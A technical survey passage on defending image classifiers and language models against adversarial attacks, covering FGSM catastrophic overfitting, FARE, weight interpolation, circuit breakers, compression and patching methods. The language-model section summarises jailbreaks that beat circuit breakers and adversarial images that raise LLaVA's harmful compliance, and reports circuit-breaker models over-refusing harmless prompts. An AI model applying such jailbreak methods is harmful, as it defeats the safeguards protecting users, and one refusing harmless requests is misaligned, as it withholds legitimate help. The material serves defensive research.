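Plain FGSM training sometimes fails abruptly. In a run from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, although the model still withstood the single-step attack used in training. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, which probably explains why plain FGSM still scores 37% in their table.

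*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) traces the failure to the fixed length of the FGSM step. The model can learn to classify correctly at exactly $\varepsilon$ from the image along the attack direction while misclassifying points in between. One collapsed model kept high accuracy under an FGSM perturbation of 6/255 but lost much of it at 2/255. PGD takes smaller steps and finds these points.

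After the collapse, the training attack no longer causes errors, so the model is in effect training on clean images. Pan saved checkpoints 100 batches apart and found that clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. An operator who watched only clean accuracy would think the model was improving. Testing with a weak attack is also misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was succeeding.

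Researchers have tried random starting points, variable step lengths and penalties on sharp changes in the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, kept the single-step attack but replaced the training loss with an upper bound on it:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \le L\big(f(x)\big) + \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_f L\big(f(x)\big) + \tfrac14\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

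The first term of the bound is the clean loss, and the other two grow when the perturbation moves the logits in a harmful direction or by a large amount. Minimising the bound therefore flattens the loss around each image, including at points that the single step skips. You and Lee report that this made several existing fast methods more robust without adding much training time.

A fix that works on one dataset can fail on another. In Pan and Yao's tests, NuAT, a method that penalises differences between clean and attacked logits, scored 50.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where multi-step training scored 26.90%. Teymourian and colleagues tested fast methods on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. Two well-known methods, N-FGSM and AAER, scored below 2% under attack. The team's own method, SORA, which shortens the attack step when the loss surface becomes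 strongly curved, scored 35.54% under attack and 84.88% on clean images. They used one published configuration for each competing method. When they searched for better settings, they found none that did well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets.

They also propose a warning signal, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the attack's starting point and the gradient at the attacked image. It adds little computation because training already computes almost everything it needs. In one FGSM run, the similarity began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

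Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights during training and restore it whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, but none of four did with it. The safeguarded runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half as long as multi-step training. Four runs are too few to establish reliability, however, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. One run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of eight points and at 7.94% with a threshold of ten.

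All these runs started from random weights. A short fine-tuning run might finish before any collapse, but the experiments don't test this. An operator using a single-step method should therefore still evaluate the final weights with a strong attack.

### Staying close to the original model

Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning doesn't compare the new model with the base model, so the model can lose abilities that the training data don't exercise. This is a particular problem for an encoder that many other systems use, such as CLIP. CLIP maps images and texts into a shared space of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. It can classify an image without further training by choosing the class description whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. Vision-language models such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder to process their image inputs.

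*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP to choose the right class on ImageNet. TeCoA's training protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes. It also controls only the direction of each embedding, so the length can change freely, although LLaVA and similar models use both.

Their alternative, FARE, ties the embedding of every attacked image to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image:

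$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the frozen original encoder and $\phi$ is the one being trained. The attacker could choose $z = x$, so a small loss also means that clean embeddings have barely moved. FARE needs no labels, and its target stays fixed because it comes from the frozen encoder. TRADES also compares attacked and clean outputs, but it takes both from the model being trained, so both can move away from the original model's outputs together.

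Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps per update. With about 1.28 million images and eleven passes for each, this comes to roughly 28 million passes. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion, so the fine-tuning adds about 0.2%. The table gives average accuracy on 13 classification datasets that neither method used for fine-tuning:

| Image encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
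|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage is fidelity. It keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training strength, while the robust accuracies are mostly similar. But on ImageNet, where TeCoA trained with labels, TeCoA has higher clean and robust accuracy.

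The averages cover datasets with very different drops in accuracy. With FARE trained at 2/255, accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 98.5% on STL-10, a set of images of everyday objects, but from 62.6% to 25.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. An operator should therefore check fidelity on the kinds of input that its users send.

The researchers then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. They tried to make it output one of six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each sentence and perturbations of up to 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with FARE trained at 4/255. The caption quality score on ordinary COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 102.4.

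FARE protects only the image input. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful prompts using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. An adversarial image with perturbations of up to 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that better jailbreak attacks could reduce the apparent benefit.

### Interpolating between two sets of weights

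After fine-tuning, an operator can mix the original weights $\theta_0$ and the new ones $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The operator can try many values of $\lambda$ after a single fine-tuning run, and the result is one network that runs as fast as the original.

Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights works best when fine-tuning has changed them only slightly. The logits then change almost in proportion to the change in the weights, so the mixed network's outputs are roughly an average of the two models' outputs. Two networks trained from different random starts usually can't be mixed this way, because they may compute similar features in different units, and averaging the weights unit by unit then combines weights that belong to different features.

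WiSE-FT, from *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), applies the formula to CLIP's weights before and after fine-tuning on a task. An intermediate $\lambda$ often gives higher accuracy than either endpoint on photographs or drawings unlike the fine-tuning images. "Robust" in the title refers to these natural changes, not to adversarial attacks. PAINT, from *Patching Open-Vocabulary Models by Interpolating Weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), uses the same formula to improve CLIP on tasks where it does badly. On nine such tasks, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed within one point of the original. The operator picks $\lambda$ by measuring accuracy on both the new task and the old ones.

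Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to adversarial attacks in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*. They fine-tuned a robust classifier separately against attacks limited by different norms, then mixed the weights. Changing the proportions shifted robustness smoothly from one type of attack to another, and some mixtures were robust to all of the types without being trained on them together.

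An operator with an undefended base model has a harder problem, because one endpoint has almost no robustness. Raising $\lambda$ generally trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but not always at an even rate. For example, Pan interpolated from averaged weights, which were still robust, to the raw weights after catastrophic overfitting. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, with a sharp bend roughly 60% to 80% of the way along. An operator choosing $\lambda$ by training loss would have had no reason to avoid the overfitted weights. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore requires measuring accuracy under a strong attack at several values.

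Mixing weights can also cause problems in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers store the typical mean and spread of their inputs, and these statistics can be wrong for the mixed weights. Pan's averaged models scored no better than chance until he recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images.

A related technique averages weights within a single training run. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of multi-step training from 44.33% to 50.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36% and increased training time by about 1%.

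### Language models: circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Searching for a jailbreak prompt is slow because an attacker can only replace whole tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. Adversarial training that runs such a search before every weight update requires a lot of computation. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training avoid the search by working on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

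Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful content no longer resemble the original ones. In simplified form, the loss is

$$c_s\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),\,h_0(x_{\text{harm}})\big)\Big) + c_r\,\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\big\|_2$$

where $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ are the activations before and after the change, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ weight the two aims. The first term disrupts the processing that leads to a harmful answer, whatever prompt set it off. The second ties harmless text to the original activations, much as FARE ties clean images to the original embeddings. The training runs no attack, so it is cheap.

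Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations. Each update uses gradient steps to find a small change to the activations that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Activations vary continuously, so a few gradient steps are enough. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) reports better protection than an earlier method that searched for prompts, with far less computation.

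The threat model in latent training differs from the real one. Some changes to the activations could not be produced by any prompt, and defending against them may make the model needlessly cautious. A real prompt can also move the activations further than the changes allowed in training did.

Scores on standard capability tests usually fall only slightly under either method. But these tests can miss over-refusal, because they consist mostly of plainly harmless questions, and over-refusal occurs mainly on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Later tests of circuit-breaker models found clearly more refusals on prompts like these.

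Later attacks also lowered the robustness estimates. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) describes an attack that broke the models every time by directly optimising the numerical representation of the input. That attack requires access to the weights, so it matters most for models that anyone can download. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people using ordinary prompts over several turns succeeded far more often than the automated attacks in the original evaluations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences, including circuit breakers, and reported success rates above 90% against most of them. Both methods make simple jailbreaks harder, but an operator shouldn't rely on either against a determined attacker.

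### Compressing a robust model

Robust networks tend to be large, so an operator may want to reduce the memory and computation they need by pruning, which sets weights to zero, or quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter. How much time these methods save depends on whether the hardware can skip the zeros or calculate at low precision.

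Compression shifts the logits slightly, and robust accuracy is more sensitive to these shifts than clean accuracy. If no logit moves by more than $e$, the predicted label can change only when the top two logits are within $2e$ of each other. Attacks push these logits together, so when a robust model classifies an attacked image correctly, the margin is often small, and a shift that is harmless on clean images can change the label. Rounding errors and adversarial perturbations can also grow as they pass through the layers. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that this growth made conventionally quantised networks more vulnerable to attack, and limited it by constraining each layer during training.

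Pruning can preserve much more robustness if it takes attacks into account. The simplest method removes the smallest weights, but a small weight may matter under attack. HYDRA (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) learns which connections to keep by minimising the adversarial training loss, and then fine-tunes those that remain. It kept more clean and robust accuracy than removing the smallest weights did, but it requires another round of adversarial training. This one-off computation offsets some of the computation saved on each query.

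For language models, moderate quantisation seems safer than pruning. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed models on measures that included toxicity, privacy and resistance to adversarial inputs. Models quantised to 4 bits largely matched the originals, but quantising to 3 bits or pruning half the weights caused clear losses.

Quantisation can also make a model look more robust than it is. Rounding gives the same output for a range of inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack may stall. An evaluator can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or build the attack on the full-precision model and then use it on the quantised one.

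Average accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity here too. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruning could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while causing disproportionate errors on a small set of unusual images.

### When a more robust model is weaker on particular inputs

Robustness can regress on individual inputs in the same way. Angioni and colleagues simulated replacing each of seven CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with each of the others. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of all test images lost their robustness (robustness negative flips). In one replacement, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, but 6.3% of images lost their robustness. Another 7.2% must have gained it, so robustness changed on about 13.5% of the images.

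To reduce these regressions, Angioni and colleagues developed robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). It starts from the new model, $f^{\text{src}}$, and fine-tunes it to solve

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \Big[\gamma L\big(y_i, f(x_i')\big) + \alpha D\big(f(x_i'), f^{\text{src}}(x_i')\big) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y^{\text{old}}(x_i') = y_i\big)\,D\big(f(x_i'), f^{\text{old}}(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

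$D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of logits, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ sum to one. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second preserves the new model's overall behaviour, and the third trains the new model to copy the old one on attacked images that the old one classified correctly.

They compared RCAT with positive-congruent training, the method of Yan and colleagues that protects answers on clean images only, and with a version of that method that trains on attacked images. The table shows average changes over ten replacements, in percentage points, relative to using the new model without fine-tuning:

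| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Negative flips | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | +4.62 | −1.58 | −15.14 | +11.05 |
| The same, on attacked images | +2.59 | −1.12 | −4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | +1.62 | −1.00 | −0.29 | −0.18 |

Fine-tuning for fidelity on clean images alone can remove most of the robustness that took a great deal of computation to create. In the worst case, positive-congruent training raised clean accuracy from 87.11% to 94.65% but reduced robust accuracy from 59.35% to 15.95%. A routine update with no security purpose could do similar damage if it used only clean data.

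RCAT avoids this damage, but it barely reduces the regressions. The average improvement is 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 test images, and the number of robustness negative flips rose in three of the ten replacements.

Regressions may also arise within a single training run. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. After epoch 116, its decision boundary fitted the adversarial examples from that epoch but misclassified some from epoch 115. To address this, they keep adversarial examples from earlier epochs and train on them again, giving more weight to those the model now gets wrong. An operator can do something similar between versions by storing the attacks the deployed model withstood and testing every update against them. These tests can reveal a regression but can't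 rule one out, because the updated model may be vulnerable to different perturbations of the same images.

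## Small patches added to a frozen network

A weight update can change a model's output for any input, so an operator can't easily rule out regressions. Adding a small component to a frozen network is less risky because the operator can often describe exactly what the component does. Such a patch can adjust the network's internal values, its output scores, its behaviour in a small part of the input space, or the text placed before each prompt to a language model.

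### MeanSparse

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the features that attackers exploit. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) argues that some of these features remain in the trained network as small variations, and that a patch can remove them with little effect on ordinary inputs.

The patch goes in front of the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. The values that arrive there come in channels, each of which measures one feature across the image. For each channel, the operator calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set. The patch then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

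$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, every value between −0.05 and 0.45 becomes 0.2, while a value of 0.5 stays the same. Values near the mean are the most common, so they should carry little information about the image. An attacker can still use them by combining many small changes, much as the attacker in the Tsipras task combines many weak features.

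All the layers share one $\alpha$, because searching for a separate threshold at each activation function would take too long. The operator tries several values and keeps the one that gives the highest robust accuracy without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. These are some of Amini and colleagues' results under Auto-PGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

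| $\alpha$ | RaWideResNet, CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.27% / 73.87% | 73.58% / 52.24% | 78.02% / 60.28% |
| 0.25 | 93.24% / 74.74% | 72.82% / 53.92% | 77.94% / 61.12% |
| 0.50 | 92.37% / 72.37% | 61.78% / 43.06% | 76.90% / 62.32% |

At $\alpha = 0.50$, one ImageNet network loses almost 12 points of clean accuracy and the other loses about one, so each model needs its own search for $\alpha$. For ImageNet, Amini and colleagues show this search only on test images. Choosing $\alpha$ on the same images used for the final score makes the gain look slightly larger than it is.

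The patch adds very little overhead. Collecting the means and standard deviations on one GPU took less than two minutes for CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half for ImageNet. Auto-PGD took 2% to 3% longer to run with the patch.

Amini and colleagues then patched the leading models on RobustBench and tested them with the full AutoAttack:

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
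| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

The patch can't replace adversarial training. On a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 49% to 56% against perturbations of 1/255, but accuracy at 4/255 stayed below 0.1%. Perturbations probably grow past the threshold as they move through an ordinarily trained network.

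### Whether MeanSparse only hides the gradient

In the flat part of the operator, a small change to the input doesn't change the output. The gradient there is zero, so Amini and colleagues add the operator after training instead of training with it. The zero gradient might also make AutoAttack stall, as it can on quantised models, and find fewer adversarial examples even if just as many exist.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran two tests on a small, adversarially trained ResNet-18. One used Square, an attack that needs no gradients because it tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. With $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy under Square rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. This suggests that part of the gain is real, but Square misses many adversarial examples that a stronger attack finds. The unpatched network's accuracy is only 49.12% under Auto-PGD.

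Their other test was an adaptive version of PGD, which maximises

$$L\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big) - \lambda \sum_i \big\| m_i \odot (z_i - z_i^{\delta}) \big\|$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^\delta$ are the values entering the $i$-th operator before and after the perturbation, and the mask $m_i$ selects those that start in the flat part. The penalty steers the attack away from changes that the operator would erase and towards features that can still pass through. The patched network's accuracy was 53.56% under this attack and 53.89% under ordinary PGD, compared with 51.56% for the unpatched network.

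That test is weak, however, because the attack designed for MeanSparse did less damage than Auto-PGD, a standard attack under which the same patched network scores 50.37%. The designed attack also leaves the zero gradients in place. An attacker could avoid them as evaluators do for quantised models, by calculating gradients as if the operator passed every value through unchanged.

RobustBench lists the patched CIFAR-10 model at 73.10% accuracy under the strongest known attack, lower than the 73.71% it lists for the same network without the patch. The two figures may come from different attacks, so the patch could still help a little. But an operator shouldn't count on the 1.6-point gain measured with AutoAttack.

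### Random Logit Scaling

An operator who serves a model over the internet can also leave the network as it is and change only the scores users see. Many black-box attacks rely on these scores. The attacker submits a slightly altered image, keeps the alteration if it shrinks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and repeats.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, disrupt this search by multiplying all the logits by a random positive number $m$, which they draw again for every query. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the original probabilities of two classes, the new ones satisfy

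$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{\exp(m f_i)}{\exp(m f_j)} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

When $p_i$ is larger than $p_j$, the ratio $p_i/p_j$ is above one, and so is any positive power of it. The classes therefore keep their order and the predicted label never changes, but the probabilities can change a lot. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the unmodified probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 with $m = 0.5$, and 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 with $m = 3$.

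Suppose an image has a true margin of 1.0 between its top two logits, and an alteration increases it to 1.2, which is bad for the attacker. If the patch multiplies the first set of logits by 4 and the second by 2, the attacker sees the margin fall from 4.0 to 2.4 and keeps the alteration. An unusually small multiplier $m$ can also make one alteration look so good that later ones seem worse even when they are better, and the search stalls.

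Dashtbani and colleagues tested the patch on an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Attackers could send 10,000 queries per image and change each pixel value by up to 12.75/255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | No patch | $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Square | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
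| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| Bandit | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% |

NES and ZO-signSGD estimate each step from 30 slightly different copies of the image, so some of the random error probably cancels out. Earlier defences that add random noise did worse against most attacks and changed some labels. For example, adding noise to the input lowered the network's accuracy by 3.4 points in the stronger setting, and the Square attack still succeeded 79% of the time.

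The protection is far from complete. With the wider range of $m$, Square succeeded on 43% of a sample of 1,000 images but on 53% of the full test set of 10,000. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the permitted pixel change, Square succeeded 85% of the time.

The patch leaves clean accuracy unchanged and causes no negative flips, but it makes the model's confidence scores less reliable. Expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of $m$ and to 4.5% with the wider one.

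The 4.5% calibration error is about what one would expect if the network assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer, since it gets 4.47% of test images wrong. With the wider range, $m$ is above 10 in 99% of queries, which pushes most top probabilities very close to one. Users can then no longer tell doubtful answers from safe ones. The operator can keep the original logits for internal use, but a customer's software that sends uncertain medical images to a doctor, for example, would stop working properly.

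### Attacks that get around altered scores

Because the patched model gives every input the same label as the base model, every adversarial example for the base model also fools the patched one. The patch only makes these examples harder to find by following scores. It has no effect on an attacker who uses the weights or a substitute model to find them.

Attacks that use only labels are unaffected for the same reason. They typically start from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies, then move it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Dashtbani and colleagues note that these attacks need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. Forcing attackers to use label-only attacks therefore has some value, especially if the operator limits queries or monitors for suspicious ones.

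An attacker can also submit each image several times and average the scores. With ten queries per image and the wider range of $m$, Square succeeded 43% of the time on ResNet-18. With 100 queries per image it succeeded 73% of the time, and the successful attacks took about 2,000 queries on average.

There may be a much cheaper way. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and the random factor cancels out of a ratio between two differences:

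$$\frac{m f_1 - m f_2}{m f_1 - m f_3} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{f_1 - f_3}$$

This ratio is zero only when the top two classes tie, so an attacker could learn from a single query how close the image is to the decision boundary. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is 0.5 for any $m$. The paper's adaptive tests use averaging instead of this ratio, so it is unknown how well such an attack would work. Returning rounded probabilities would make the attack harder, because most of them round to one or zero when $m$ is large.

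AAA, a related defence introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2022, also keeps the predicted label but alters the scores by a fixed rule. It adjusts the logits so that the attacker's loss appears to follow a wave. In some places the loss seems to rise when it is falling, which traps the attacker's search in a false minimum. AAA slightly reduces calibration error, from 2.7% to 2.2%, but it runs 100 optimisation steps on the logits for each query, while random scaling needs only a multiplication.

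A fixed rule is easier to exploit. Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack follows the apparent loss downwards until it has failed to make progress several times in a row, then follows it upwards until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating between the two. This raised Square's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%, although the average successful attack took about 2,900 queries instead of 115.

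### Repairing one layer with a linear program

An operator may have a list of inputs on which the model fails and want a guarantee that the next version handles them correctly. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes how to calculate a change that corrects the model's output on every listed input. Fine-tuning on the list doesn't guarantee this, and it can make other answers worse.

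The calculation is difficult in an ordinary network because each weight has two effects. In a network with ReLU hidden units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, all the inputs that switch on the same units form a linear region. Within that region, the network's output is a linear function of the input. Changing a weight alters this function and also moves the region's boundaries. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, increasing a weight from 1 to 2 moves a boundary from $x = 1$ to $x = 0.5$. A given input can therefore end up in a different region as a weight varies, which can abruptly change how the output depends on that weight.

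Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. A frozen copy determines which units are on, and an editable copy uses that pattern to calculate the output, so the boundaries can't move. If the operator changes only one layer of the editable copy, the output at each input is a linear function of the changes.

Their example network outputs −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. The repair should bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are changes to two first-layer weights and $\Delta_4$ is a change to a bias, the new outputs are

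$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The smallest total change that meets both requirements is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$ and $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$, with the bias left alone. It gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. In general, the method solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\big(N(x) + J_x \Delta\big) \le b_x \ \text{ for every listed input } x$$

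The matrix $J_x$ records how much each output changes with each weight, and $A_x$ and $b_x$ express the requirement, which for a classifier is that the correct class's logit is at least as high as every other. When the method measures the size of $\Delta$ by the sum of the changes or by the largest one, finding the smallest $\Delta$ is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The solution corrects all the listed inputs with the smallest possible change to that layer. If no solution exists, the software proves this, and the operator can try another layer.

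The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once, such as every image on the line between a clear digit and a foggy version of it. Within a linear region, the output at any point lies between the outputs at the corners, so correcting the corners is enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur can find these corners quickly only for one- or two-dimensional sets.

The guarantees don't cover other inputs, since the edited weights affect the whole input space. A small weight change can also have a large effect on behaviour. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, tested an earlier method from Goldberger and colleagues that also searches for the smallest weight change. Using it to change the label of one image lowered MNIST accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and changing 25 labels lowered accuracy to 6.7%.

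Using two copies doubles the number of parameters and can nearly double the computation for each query. The repaired network's output can also jump suddenly, because the functions on either side of a frozen boundary may no longer meet. These jumps are a drawback in a model that is supposed to withstand small perturbations.

### REASSURE: a patch for one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the weights of the original network $f$ unchanged and adds a small network $h$ that is active only in and very near a faulty region $\mathcal{A}$. The repaired network outputs $f(x) + h(x)$.

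A linear region is bounded by flat surfaces, so a list of inequalities $a_i x \le b_i$ describes it. REASSURE builds a support function $g(x)$ from these inequalities. The function equals one everywhere inside the region and falls to zero just outside it, and a setting $\gamma$ controls how steeply it falls. REASSURE also uses a linear program to find the smallest linear correction $p(x)$ that makes the output acceptable throughout the region. It combines the two as

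$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

where $K$ is at least as large as the correction can be anywhere. Inside the region $g(x) = 1$, so the $K$ terms cancel and $h(x) = p(x)$. Where $g(x) = 0$, both ReLU terms receive a value of zero or less, so $h(x) = 0$.

One of Fu and Li's examples is a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should output a number between 0 and 2. In one region its output is $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which ranges from 0 to 3. Subtracting a third of this output throughout the region brings it within the required range. The largest change is 1, at the corner where the output was 3, and no valid repair could change the output there by less.

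Fu and Li proved that, for a large enough $\gamma$, the patch corrects every input in the faulty region and changes nothing in regions that don't touch it. Outputs in neighbouring regions can change slightly, but a neighbour that met the requirement before the patch still meets it afterwards. A later patch therefore can't undo an earlier one. The repaired network's output also has no sudden jumps.

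Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled network on three tasks. Both methods made every requested correction, with these effects on accuracy:

| Model and number of repairs | Before | Decoupled network | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier, 100 images | 98.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 87 regions | 97.9% | 85.6% | 97.8% |
| Modified AlexNet, 50 images | 83.1% | 68.9% | 81.3% |

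The collision-avoidance network has only three inputs and 125 hidden units. It recommends a turn based on the position and direction of another aircraft, and the repairs made it obey one safety rule. REASSURE repaired 10 regions in 1.0 seconds and all 87 in 2.5 seconds, while the decoupled network took 3.0 and 26.0 seconds. Most of the difference came from a separate program that listed the regions' corners for the decoupled network, whose linear program took less than a second to solve.

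REASSURE's drawback is that the network grows with every repair. Each repaired region added 66 parameters on average to a collision-avoidance network of about 3,000, so around 45 repairs would double its size. The decoupled network is twice the original size regardless of how many repairs it contains.

The growth is far greater for image models because the patch has to describe each region in terms of every pixel. For AlexNet, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer, which needed only 0.1% as many extra parameters. Each repair still added about 500,000 parameters, so 50 repairs would add roughly 25 million to a network of 60 million. Attaching the patch there also weakens the guarantee, because the patch affects every image whose features at that layer fall in or very near the repaired region. This may explain why accuracy fell by almost two points.

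### Why repairs don't make a model robust

REASSURE's result on MNIST shows how little a local repair helps with other inputs. The 100 repaired images came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting them raises test accuracy by exactly one percentage point, from 98.0% to 99.0%. The repaired images can therefore account for the entire improvement, and the same is true for repairs of 10, 20 and 50 images.

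An attacker can use inputs other than the listed ones. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can vary 3,072 pixel values at once, and the permitted perturbations of a single image can cross a great many linear regions. Even the tiny collision-avoidance network had 87 faulty regions for one rule. The attacker can rerun the attack on the repaired model to look for a faulty region that the operator hasn't found.

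The operator could keep finding and repairing failures, but each REASSURE patch is local and leaves distant inputs unchanged. This preserves fidelity on those inputs but doesn't protect them from adversarial attacks. Adversarial training changes weights that all inputs share, so training on one adversarial example can help with others, at some risk to fidelity. Provable repair is better suited to a rule over a few measured quantities, where the operator can list every faulty region, than to images.

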